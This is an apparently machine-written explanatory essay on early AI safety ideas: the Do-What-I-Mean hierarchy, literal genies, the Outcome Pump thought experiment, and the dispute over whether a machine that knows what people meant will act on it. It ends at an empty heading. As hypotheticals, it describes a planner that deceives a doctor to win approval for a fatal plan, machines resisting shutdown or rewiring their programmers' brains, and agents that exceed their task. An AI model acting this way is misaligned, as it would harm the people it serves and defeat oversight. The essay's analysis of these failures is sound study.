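# Safe Genies and the Do-What-I-Mean Hierarchy in Early AI Safety Writing

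## What is the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy?

The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy ranks possible AI systems by how well they model the people who give them orders. A system at the bottom has a description of its task but no model of the person who set it. A system at the top works out what that person, or everyone, would ask for with far better knowledge and reasoning, and does that instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the ranking in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a short page on Arbital, a reference website that has since closed. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI.

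Yudkowsky is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and plan across as many fields as a person can, perhaps much better. Do-What-I-Mean, or DWIM, is such a machine's ability to make better plans by using an explicit model of what its user wants or believes. He assumes the AGI is "aligned", meaning that it already pursues the goals its builders meant to give it. The levels therefore measure how much the machine understands, because he assumes it will act on what it understands.

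Suppose a doctor gives a very capable system one request: "cure this patient's cancer".

- Level 0, no understanding of intentions. The system proposes a plan that removes the cancer, and the plan may kill the patient. The doctor has to notice this and veto it, because the system has no information that the patient's survival matters.
- Level 1, Do What You Don't Know I Dislike. The system has a general notion of human health and knows that people care about it. Its plan seals off the blood vessels that the surgery cuts, though nobody asked for that, and so it needs fewer rounds of questions before the doctor can approve it.
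- Level 2, Do What You Know I Understood. The system also models what the doctor expects to happen. If the doctor expects the patient to go home within a week and the system predicts two months in hospital, it reports the difference before starting.
- Level 3, Do What I Know I Mean (DWIKIM). The system has a psychological model of the doctor's preferences, which it might have built by reading a mass of online writing. It infers why the doctor made the request: out of a wish for this person to be healthier.
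- Level 4, Do What I Don't Know I Mean (DWIDKIM). The system notices that some further fact would change the doctor's mind. Perhaps the tumour grows so slowly that the treatment would do more harm than the disease. It warns the doctor.
- Level 5, extrapolated volition. The system does what the doctor, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the system and better at weighing arguments. That may or may not include curing this patient.

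Yudkowsky applies the cancer example only to levels 0, 1 and 3. The cases at the other levels extend it based on his definitions. He named the levels but didn't number them, so the numbers are only for convenience. In the names, "I" is the user and "you" is the machine, so Level 1 is an instruction to do anything except what the machine knows the user dislikes.

A higher level is not automatically better, and Yudkowsky lists six risks of moving up his six levels. One is that a machine with an accurate model of its programmers may be closer to being able to deceive them if something else goes wrong.

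### Arbital and the origin of the page

Yudkowsky had the idea for Arbital and first proposed it around the summer of 2014, but was turned down, according to *Arbital postmortem* (2018) by Alexei Andreev, who later helped build the site. The founders hoped to create a successor to Wikipedia, but the site mostly covered mathematics and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote much of the material between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a 2025 guide by the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong. The project ended in 2017. When the LessWrong team moved the surviving pages to their own site, they estimated in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words.

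The hierarchy accounts for a few hundred of those. Arbital's *By Editor* index lists the page under Yudkowsky's name. The page probably dates from early 2016, because Yudkowsky was working on neighbouring pages then. He started *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) on 15 March and last edited *Task identification problem* (2016) nine days later. The hierarchy's top level is older. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for what he then called Friendly AI.

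The hierarchy is best read as a vocabulary for saying how much a machine understands about its user, rather than as a theory. People otherwise tend to discuss that understanding as if it were all or nothing. The page describes each level in a few sentences and gives no mathematics, no test for deciding which level a system has reached, and no argument that a system must acquire the abilities in this order. A machine could plausibly have a good model of human psychology and still report surprises to its user poorly, which would put it at Level 3 in one respect and below Level 2 in another. The hierarchy is not among the 38 Arbital pages that the LessWrong team's guide recommends.

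### Teitelman's DWIM

Warren Teitelman coined the phrase in 1966, fifty years before the page was written (The Daily Omnivore, *Do What I Mean*, 2012). He programmed in Lisp, a language that early AI researchers favoured. His DWIM package corrected programmers' trivial errors, much as a spell checker does for prose, sometimes automatically and sometimes after checking with the user. Teitelman and Larry Masinter, a colleague at the Xerox PARC research laboratory, later described DWIM as a philosophy of interface design, in which a system should "make reasonable interpretations when given unrecognized input".

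Any program that guesses what its user meant will sometimes guess wrong, and a wrong guess does more damage if the program acts on it without asking. Teitelman therefore had to choose whether his package would ask first. The same choice arises at Level 4 of the hierarchy, where Yudkowsky says that a system should normally warn the user rather than simply do what it thinks the user would have said.

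Teitelman's DWIM package, however, stepped in to repair input that the computer could not make sense of. Yudkowsky applied the name to commands that are well formed but leave out part of what the speaker wants. A machine could parse "Cure this patient's cancer" perfectly and still kill the patient.

Other AI safety writers have used the phrase for different ideas. AISafety.info's *What is "Do what I mean"?* applies it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal in which the designers hide the goal from the AI, which has to work it out from what people tell it and the examples they give. The page also cites AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who discussed combining a "do what we mean" system with a "do what we say" subsystem for added safety.

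### Genies, oracles and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "genie" for a system that carries out a limited task given by its user, then waits for the next one. Yudkowsky calls this a task-directed AGI, or Task AGI. His Arbital article *Task-directed AGI* adds that a task must be possible to finish with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Cure this patient's cancer" can meet this condition, but "Make people as healthy as possible" cannot, because more effort would always make people a little healthier.

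Bostrom's sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals on its own judgement. It might cure the patient unasked, or it might decide that its efforts would do more good elsewhere. An oracle only answers questions, possibly from a restricted set, so it would describe a treatment and leave the doctors to give it. Arbital classifies an oracle as a special kind of genie.

Most of the hierarchy concerns genies, but a Level 5 system does what people would want under ideal conditions, so it no longer needs them to ask. In the discussion beneath the Arbital page, Yudkowsky's example of a friendly sovereign is an AI that runs something like coherent extrapolated volition and decides by itself what is a good idea in the long term.

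Yudkowsky thought that a safe genie might be easier to build than a safe sovereign, though in his words this might only reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie can ask its user questions before and during the job, if it recognises that something is ambiguous. Its builders can try to limit its powers to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. An adequate description of "cure cancer", which would have to rule out dead patients and other bad side effects, may also be simpler than a description of everything people value.

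Bostrom's genie only has to take orders, and need not take them literally. The word "genie" can mislead because in stories a genie grants a wish to the letter and ruins the person who made it. Yudkowsky had used a similar figure in an earlier thought experiment about a device he named the Outcome Pump. The older meaning is still in use. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* includes a case in which someone asks an AI agent to deal with spam calls and it gets the person's phone number changed.

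### What the builders of a genie would have to solve

Value identification is the problem of specifying which outcomes are valuable so that an advanced system can tell them from the rest. Arbital's *Value identification problem* illustrates it with a machine that is asked to make people happy and fills the universe with the smallest objects capable of happiness. The main difficulty Yudkowsky foresaw is that human values are too complicated for any short description to capture. Even a request that sounds narrow, such as "Cure cancer, but avoid any bad side effects," can raise the problem, because sorting bad side effects from harmless ones requires knowing what people consider bad.

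Task identification is the narrower problem of specifying one limited goal and what counts as achieving it acceptably. Yudkowsky described it as mainly a matter of communication. His running example is a machine asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. He wrote that it should not paint everything in the world pink to be sure of catching every car, or use white paint on the grounds that it is cheaper and looks pink under pink light.

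Showing the machine an example does not settle what the programmer means. If a programmer holds up a picture of a pink car to a webcam, the machine receives only pixels, and it might adopt the goal of producing more pink pixels. Christiano, commenting on the same page, relayed a case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn that suggests the worry was realistic. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot instead positioned it far from the slot, where it looked to the robot's cameras as if it were inside. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed this by giving the system information about the position of the robot's joints, and he conceded that such a simple case does not show the full difficulty.

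Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things in a system's model of the world that a human concept refers to. A medical system might start with a model made of organs and tissues and later replace it with one made of molecules. "The patient" then has to pick out the same living person in the new model, even though that model may contain no single item that corresponds to a person. The LessWrong team's guide to the Arbital articles emphasizes this kind of change, since an advanced system's representation of the world is likely to shift in unforeseen ways as it becomes smarter.

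A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it sometimes misjudges what that is. A system that orders the wrong scan because it misread the doctor's note can still be intent-aligned, but one that reads the note correctly and orders whichever scan earns the hospital most is not. Christiano defended a similar idea in his exchange with Yudkowsky under the Arbital page on task-directed AGI, arguing that mistakes about what people want need not be catastrophic as long as the system is trying to do what they want. Yudkowsky replied that this assumed a solution to the hardest part, which is getting a powerful system to try to do this.

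Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to manipulate its overseers. In Yudkowsky's example, if someone presses an abort button while the car-painting machine is halfway through building a swarm of tiny robots, the robots have to switch off along with the machine. Corrigibility has no level of its own in the hierarchy, and the definition of Level 3 allows a system that understands its user very well but resists being switched off.

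Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, the parent page of the hierarchy, connects several of these problems. To find a safe plan, a genie needs to identify its task and do "as much value identification as is needed" to have a rough idea of which resulting worlds its user would find acceptable. The phrase leaves the amount open. A machine that vetoes nothing and submits every side effect to a doctor might need very little, while a machine that acts on what the doctor would want after years of reflection might need nearly all of it. This leaves open at which levels the builder has to solve value identification, and how far up the hierarchy an obedient system has to go if it only needs to cure the patient and stop.

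## Where did the literal genie come from, and what was it meant to prove?

Three old stories about wishes that go wrong recur in writing about dangerous machines. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom do his job of fetching water. The broom works efficiently, but the boy has forgotten the words that stop it, and he is close to drowning by the time the sorcerer comes home. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and lets out a jinni who has sworn, after centuries inside, to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman survives by goading the jinni into showing how he fit into such a small jar, then closing the lid.

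W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) comes closest to what AI safety writers have in mind. A dried paw grants three wishes to each of three owners. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works comes to tell the family that the machinery has killed him. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. The parents wish their son back, hear knocking in the dark, and use the last wish to send away whatever is outside.

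The trouble is different in each story. The boy cannot stop the broom. The jinni is an enemy. The paw gives the father exactly what he asked for, but in a way he would have refused if he had known it beforehand.

### Wiener and the magic of automation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He returned to these stories in three works. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he used them to sort decision-making machines into two types. He compared machines that cannot learn to the Monkey's Paw. Such a machine follows its rules completely literally, so he wrote that people should not let it decide anything important until they have examined those rules. The Bottled Djinnee was his comparison for machines that can learn, which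 are not obliged to decide as people would have decided, or in a way they would accept.

On this account, literalness is a defect of simple machines, and learning corrects it but doesn't remove the danger. Wiener worried mostly that people might hand a machine their responsibility for choosing between good and evil. He thought they could do the same with bureaus, armies and corporations, which he regarded as machines made of human beings.

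Wiener (1960), in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a checkers program could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He therefore rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. He worried most about speed. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not know to switch it off until it is too late. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output might go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons might win on points while the country was destroyed, if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

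The article's most famous passage warns that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener did not claim that every badly stated purpose leads to disaster.

Wiener drew the moral of the stories most plainly in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc*. He wrote that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and fulfils a request as worded, even if the person meant something else or should have asked for something wiser. He expected automation, especially automation that learns, to be literal-minded in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier scheme, in which learning separated the djinnee from the paw. Perhaps he was now thinking about a machine's goal rather than its methods, since a program can find inventive ways to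 win while still following its definition of winning literally.

Wiener also explained that ordinary wishes seldom end like the one in Jacobs's story because people usually get what they want in stages. They compare each stage with what they expected, and turn back if it looks wrong. They lose that chance when a machine runs the whole process internally and nobody can inspect it until it has reached the goal. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could seize when it headed for a tree. Fail-safe devices did not reassure him much, because engineers can build them only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. He added that vague purposes had done little harm in the past because people lacked the technical means to carry them out thoroughly.

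Wiener argued only by analogy and did not try to show that a sufficiently careful wish would fail. He did identify great power and no opportunity to intervene as two conditions that make a bad wish dangerous.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that careful wording could not solve the problem. The essay opens with an extract from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to draft wishes that even a malicious genie could not twist. The project's Wish for Immortality, version 1.1, is written in legalistic detail and even specifies how many consecutive days of illness the wisher will accept. The genie in Yudkowsky's essay has no mind, so it cannot be malicious.

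The Outcome Pump is a device with a tiny time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and the machine resets time unless that outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads, which looks like luck to the user. The device cannot break the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too improbable, it suffers a mechanical failure before the outcome happens.

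The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, and Yudkowsky calls the resulting rule the "future function". If an outcome would naturally happen with probability *p*, and the machine resets it with probability *r*, then its final probability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*). For example, if a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

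The same trick works when the user does not know the best result available. Suppose a mysterious machine produces money, and the user sets the chance of a reset at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The $100 result is then ten times as likely to avoid a reset. A function that continues this pattern for larger sums pushes the outcome towards the most money the machine can produce.

Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine using a wheelchair while their elderly mother is inside a burning building. The Outcome Pump does not accept English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the software pick out the rest of her body, and defines the future function by her distance from the centre of the building. The further away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes, the building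 comes apart, and the blast hurls the mother's body into the air and away from the building's former centre.

The device has a safety feature called an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, which is supposed to rule out results that the user would hate. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam drops out of the sky and kills them. The feature effectively selects for futures in which nobody presses the button, whether because the user is content or because the user is dead.

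The user could add a clause forbidding any future in which the building's materials end up scattered over a large volume, but the mother could then fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Ruling out falls would still allow other deaths, and ruling out her death would still allow burns. Yudkowsky gives more examples of the user's preferences. The user would rather a firefighter walked her out than a giant purple monster seized her, but would prefer the monster to the fire. A wormhole to a desert island is better than death but worse than having her home with her family. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching help, though better if it lived. Yudkowsky also asks whether saving her would be worth the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy and memory of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor, and whether the answer changes if she has eighteen months to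 live anyway.

People would reject a plan to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and don't want her to, not because they have a stored rule against it. Someone who writes clauses into a wish is trying to record such judgments one at a time, for every path that events could take. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a machine to add by entering each sum separately, so that a machine with an entry for fifteen plus fifteen still needs another for fifteen plus sixteen.

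He then divides genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell "I wish for you to do what I should wish for"; those for which no wish is safe, such as the Outcome Pump; and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all of the wisher's standards of judgement would be safe, but the wisher would not need to wish for anything, because the genie could simply act on those standards.

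Yudkowsky uses "entire" to refer to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. The human brain is finite, so some finite description would cover every judgement a person might make. He thinks it would be long, because people value many things that do not reduce to happiness or to leaving descendants. In a note he added in 2024, he insisted that the example contains no AI and that its point is how much information human values contain.

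### The argument in steps

Without the fire and the time machine, the argument looks like this:

1. A powerful genie can bring about what the wisher asked for in an enormous number of ways, most of which the wisher has never imagined.
2. It chooses among them only by how well they satisfy the wish as the wisher specified it.
3. Whether a given way is acceptable can depend on any of the wisher's values, which are numerous and have no short description.
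4. The wisher cannot tell in advance which of those values will matter.
5. Nobody gets to look at the genie's choice and reject it before it happens.
6. Therefore the only safe wish is one that contains all of the wisher's values.

Yudkowsky does not state the fifth step, but the story depends on it. The user gets no preview and can object only by pressing a button after the explosion.

Yudkowsky offers one piece of evidence from outside the thought experiment for the claim that people fail to imagine most of the options. Some early biologists believed that natural selection between groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding when this kept the population at a sustainable size. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females, which kept numbers down very effectively. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists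 had considered only solutions they would have used themselves. The example is a good one because selection has no intentions, so the result cannot be explained as a deliberate misreading of what the researchers wanted.

The outcome depends more on the strength of the search than is clear from the story. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary rescue has a natural probability of 1 in 10 and leaves the mother 30 metres from the centre of the building, while the explosion has a probability of 1 in a million and leaves her 300 metres away. If the chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to distance, the rescue is still 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion moves her ten times as far from the centre, but the rescue is naturally 100,000 times as likely, so the user would have to reward the fifth power of the distance to make the two equally likely. With the sixth power,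 the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue.

So a device that only nudged the odds would mostly bring firefighters. The gas main explodes in Yudkowsky's story because he assumes a future function steep enough to overwhelm the natural odds. More exotic failures also depend on the genie's power. A wish needs a clause about Bach only if the genie can reach futures in which Bach's music disappears, and the wider the range of futures it can reach, the more values the wish has to include. Yudkowsky allows for this when he exempts genies of little power, and again when he says the problem gets worse for wishes that are longer-term or wider in range than a rescue. His later proposals for task-directed AI rely on that exemption, which the essay's conclusion makes easy to overlook.

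Weak search does not make a wish safe, however. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) collects cases from that year in which an AI agent, a program that acts for its user, completed its task in a way that nobody wanted. One got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. This took some ingenuity, but nothing like control over the future. A weak search can find loopholes close to the obvious route, while a stronger one finds stranger loopholes with worse consequences, even after the wisher has closed the obvious ones.

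The conclusion depends at least as much on the step about inspection. If an Outcome Pump displayed the future it had selected and waited for permission, the user would see the gas main explode and refuse, then see the fall from the window in the next future and refuse again. The user would never have to write down everything that matters about a mother, because recognising a horrible plan is much easier than listing the features of every horrible plan beforehand. Inspecting a plan before the machine carries it out is called vetting. Where vetting works, the wish can leave out most human values, because the person vetting the plan still has them.

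Vetting the genie's plan may not work, because the plan could be too long for a person to check or do its damage decades later. The Regret Button suggests a worse problem. If the device selected for futures in which the user approved the plan, it would favour futures in which the user misread the screen. Vetting therefore adds safety only if the genie is not also searching for ways to get past it, which is harder to guarantee when the search is stronger. Wiener had left the matter at roughly the same point, with people unable to follow what the machine was doing and possibly not knowing when to turn it off.

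Both objections are compatible with the claim that human values are complicated. Someone could accept that a full description of those values would be very long and still deny that every genie needs one.

### Later genies, and one earlier one

Yudkowsky had earlier taken the literal genie less seriously. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, he called it the Devil's Contract problem and complained that people raised it far more often than its severity and probability warranted. He described two versions. In the "diabolic" version, the machine resents its orders and interprets them to suit its own wishes, so someone who asks for renewed youth is turned into an infant. In the "golemic" version, named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, the machine does not understand what the person wants. His golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish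 dishes until they are as thin as paper. He acknowledged taking both golem examples from a Terry Pratchett novel.

He pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations, with readings that fulfil its spirit near the centre and readings that fulfil only its letter around the edges. A diabolic machine chooses the edge on purpose, while a golemic one cannot tell the centre from the edge and lands at random. The 2007 essay's main addition was a machine that can end up at the edge quite reliably without any resentment. Its Outcome Pump picks whichever outcome its function scores highest, and extreme outcomes often score highest.

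The remedy hardly changed in those six years. In 2001 he observed that people who decide to cross a street do not worry that they might take "crossing" to mean paving it over, because a mind has no trouble interpreting wishes it generates itself. He therefore wanted to build into the AI whatever in people produces their wishes, so that it would come up with the same ones, and he had little interest in a machine that merely obeyed. The safe genie of 2007, which shares all of the wisher's standards, is the same idea. He also discussed an AI that kills everyone by converting the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He commented that the example shocks people because they can all see that this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how they see it might need no compromises in its design.

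In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, then at MIRI, describe an unstoppable "Golem Genie" who promises to return in fifty years. On that day you must supply a complete and consistent set of moral principles, which the genie will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anybody explains to it. The two properties that matter are its "superpower", the ability to reach its goals by methods that confound human expectations, and its "literalness", the tendency to recognise only precise specifications and ignore what people would call common sense.

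Muehlhauser and Helm then give the genie one moral theory after another. If it were told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny blissful minds, much like the happiness machine in Arbital's later example. If it were told to minimise suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone. If it were told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it could rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, which would be easier than building a utopia and would also stop their desires from conflicting. Muehlhauser and Helm would not trust the genie with any moral theory that philosophers have produced in more than two thousand years of debate.

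As an argument against enforcing any existing moral theory on the whole universe, this is hard to fault. But the Golem Genie is what Bostrom calls a sovereign, since it acts without waiting for further orders. A sovereign's need for a complete morality does not show that a machine also needs one for a small job, such as getting one person out of a building, which is all Yudkowsky's user wanted. The philosopher John Danaher, who discussed the paper in a series for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treated the thought experiment as a version of the argument that AI will bring about doomsday, which seems a fair description of its scope.

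Muehlhauser and Helm also quote a 1984 warning from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which raises a difficulty absent from the genie stories. Minsky agreed that delegating a wish is dangerous, and more so when the servant has a wider choice of methods. But he added that people flatter themselves when they think they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," he wrote. If he was right, even a servant that could read the wisher's mind perfectly might not find a goal definite enough to carry out.

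In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this failure "perverse instantiation". It happens when an AI satisfies its goal in a way that its programmers did not foresee and would hate. An AI told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into permanent grins, since that is more efficient than thinking of jokes. Programmers could add that it must not interfere directly with anyone's facial muscles, but Danaher, writing for the IEET, reports that Bostrom expected this clause to fail too. The AI could, for instance, reach the muscles through the brain. As in the burning building example, each added clause leaves another loophole.

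Because Bostrom's genie is intelligent, unlike Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, he had to answer the objection that it would surely know what its programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his chapter on such failures, answers that it would know, but that its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant. The guide also notes that a team has to succeed in building an extraordinarily competent machine before it can fail in this way. The team then gets no second try, whereas builders who make small mistakes with weak machines can correct them and carry on.

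The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers the legend of King Midas, which he used in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, then found that this included his food. His request was understood as he meant it, but he had not considered how he would eat. The mistake was in his purpose rather than in the method used to carry it out, which brings the story close to Wiener's warning of 1960. A machine at Level 2 of the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy, which alerts its user when its prediction differs from what the user expects, might have saved Midas by asking about his food.

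### Malice, literalism and indifference

In stories, it rarely matters why a wish goes wrong, but fans of popular fiction distinguish between two kinds of genie. *Jackass Genie*, an entry in TV Tropes, an online catalogue of storytelling conventions, contrasts a genie who looks for the most nightmarish reading of a wish with a Literal Genie, who supplies only what the words state. The technical argument depends on a third kind, which gives no weight to anything outside its goal.

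Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a designed mind would not become resentful or rebellious by itself, because those tendencies evolved in humans as our ancestors competed for status within tribes. He thought films had trained people to worry about the wrong thing. Someone who fears a rebellion adds one restraint after another, but the restraints are needed only once the machine's goals no longer match those of its builders.

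The Outcome Pump goes wrong because of its user's literal specification, which records one measurable feature of a rescue and leaves out the rest. The user gives the device a photograph and a distance, and it applies the distance correctly. Literalism in a machine is a failure of interpretation, which a better understanding of language and context would reduce. That understanding would not fix the Outcome Pump. Even if the device understood English and family life perfectly, the gas main would still explode as long as the device selected futures by distance alone.

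An indifferent genie can look malicious. The falling beam seems meant to silence the victim, but it falls because a dead person cannot press the button. Someone who saw only the result could not tell which kind of genie had caused it, but the difference matters for preventing the next accident. Teaching an indifferent machine more about what people mean will not help by itself. Its builders have to make the neglected values count in its choices, restrict the choices it can make, or keep somebody in a position to refuse.

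The description of the Golem Genie blurs the distinction between failing to understand a request and failing to act on that understanding. Muehlhauser and Helm use "literalness" to cover both a genie that can take in only a precise specification and one that acts without regard for what people value. The first description sounds odd for a machine supposed to be cleverer than any human, and critics have mostly attacked the genie argument on that point. The argument still holds if the second description can be true without the first, so that a machine could understand a request perfectly and still not act on it.

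## If a machine understands what we meant, will it do it?

Critics have often called the genie argument incoherent. They argue that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would have to understand people well enough to know that nobody who asks for happiness wants to spend their life attached to a drip. On this view, a machine that took its orders literally would be too stupid to be dangerous.

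Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, made this objection in 2006 to one of Yudkowsky's scenarios. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal came from a neural network trained to recognise smiling people. The AI works well during development, but once it has built molecular factories, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network puts them in the same category as smiling people. Hibbard replied that this AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

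### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. His main example came from a MIRI FAQ, which suggested that a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observed that we would question the sanity of any person who proposed this. He argued only that the machine in the story contradicts itself, not that intelligence makes a machine kind.

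Such a machine would know that some of its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it must cut searches short when resources run out. To go ahead with a plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip, it would have to dismiss its programmers when they told it that the plan resulted from an error caused by these limits. Loosemore called the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility," which holds that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no context can make it suspect its own reasoning. He thought that a machine that knew it was fallible but behaved as if it were not would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

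He traced the assumption to a style of design in which an AI has explicit goal statements and ranks possible states of the world by how well they satisfy them. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Because no single line of code holds the goal in such a system, no single mistake can ruin it. He wrote that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, whereas about seven billion of the other type existed in the form of human beings.

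His argument is strongest on where a machine gets its concepts. A machine that can hold a conversation has learned what "happiness" means from a lot of context, and it uses that concept whenever it predicts what people will do. It would choose the drip only if its goal contained a second, much cruder concept of happiness and nothing compared the two. Loosemore's supporters on LessWrong said that nobody would have a reason to separate a machine's goals from its knowledge in this way, and that doing so would take extra work.

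The claim that the machine would repair itself is weaker. In the 2014 abstract, Loosemore expected it to "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". In the version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he expected it to become less unstable and "(probably) safer". Even the milder prediction needs a further premise, because a machine that detected a conflict between its goal and its programmers' wishes could remove the conflict by disregarding the programmers.

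Loosemore also discussed a remedy from a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky, in which code compares the machine's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. He added that one could also try to write code for "the legendary DWIM instruction" and get it wrong. Loosemore found the brain-rewiring example odd, because a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting should have asked them before rewiring their brains.

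He is right if the machine must consult the programmers before every action, including any action that would affect their answer. Yudkowsky's machine instead maximises a quantity, and asking the programmers is only one way to raise it. Which machine gets built depends on how someone writes the checking code, not on how intelligent the finished machine is.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013, under a title that became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finding himself in a heap of ashes. In this scenario, the machine understood him perfectly well and was able to help him, and nobody had built it to hate him, but his meaning had no influence on what it did.

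Bensinger distinguished a machine's model of the world from its goals. Greater intelligence improves the model, which will eventually include an excellent account of what people meant by their instructions. But the machine will aim to do what they meant only if its goals refer to what they meant. Otherwise, it can treat their meaning like any other fact about the world, such as the boiling point of water, using it when it helps achieve its goals and ignoring it when it doesn't.

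He also pointed out that programmers have to write the first goals while the machine is still immature and they do not fully understand their own values. The machine may later become clever enough to see their mistake, but by then it will judge the mistake by the goals it already has. The programmers cannot get around this by telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough to know what those are, because they have to write that instruction too, in terms the immature machine can apply. Bensinger accepted that an AI that really cared about its programmers' intentions would be safe, but he thought Loosemore was wrong to treat this as a shortcut, because working out how to build such an AI was the whole problem.

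A commenter replying to Loosemore in the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identified the disagreement more exactly, suggesting that the machine in these stories need not think its logic infallible. It can be uncertain about every belief it holds and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken, because it has nothing to check the goal against. If it aims to bring human brains into a certain chemical state, a protest from the programmers gives it accurate information about them but no evidence that it has the chemistry wrong.

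For example, a doctor asks a toy planner to destroy a tumour. The planner considers three plans and makes three predictions about each, all accurate. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Tumour destroyed | Doctor would approve, knowing everything | Doctor says yes when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Fatal dose of radiation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same dose, described to the doctor as harmless | 100% | 0% | 99% |

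If the planner ranks plans only by the chance of destroying the tumour, it picks one of the fatal doses. It predicts that the doctor would be horrified, but the ranking doesn't use this prediction, so making it more accurate wouldn't change which plan the planner picks.

Suppose the builders add the doctor's informed approval to the score, multiplied by a weight *w*. Surgery scores 0.90 + 0.95*w* and each fatal plan scores 1.00, so surgery wins once *w* is above about 0.105. If the builders reward the doctor's answer instead, the deceptive plan scores 1.00 + 0.99*w*, which beats surgery at every positive weight. Yudkowsky expected this trouble from badly written DWIM code. The planner understands the doctor equally well in all these versions, but its choice depends on which prediction the builders add to the score and how much weight they give it.

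Loosemore could fairly answer that nobody would build a general intelligence whose goal is separate from its knowledge of people. The example shows only that accurate knowledge of people will not add their approval to a machine's goal, and builders may still add it themselves.

### What did the early writers claim?

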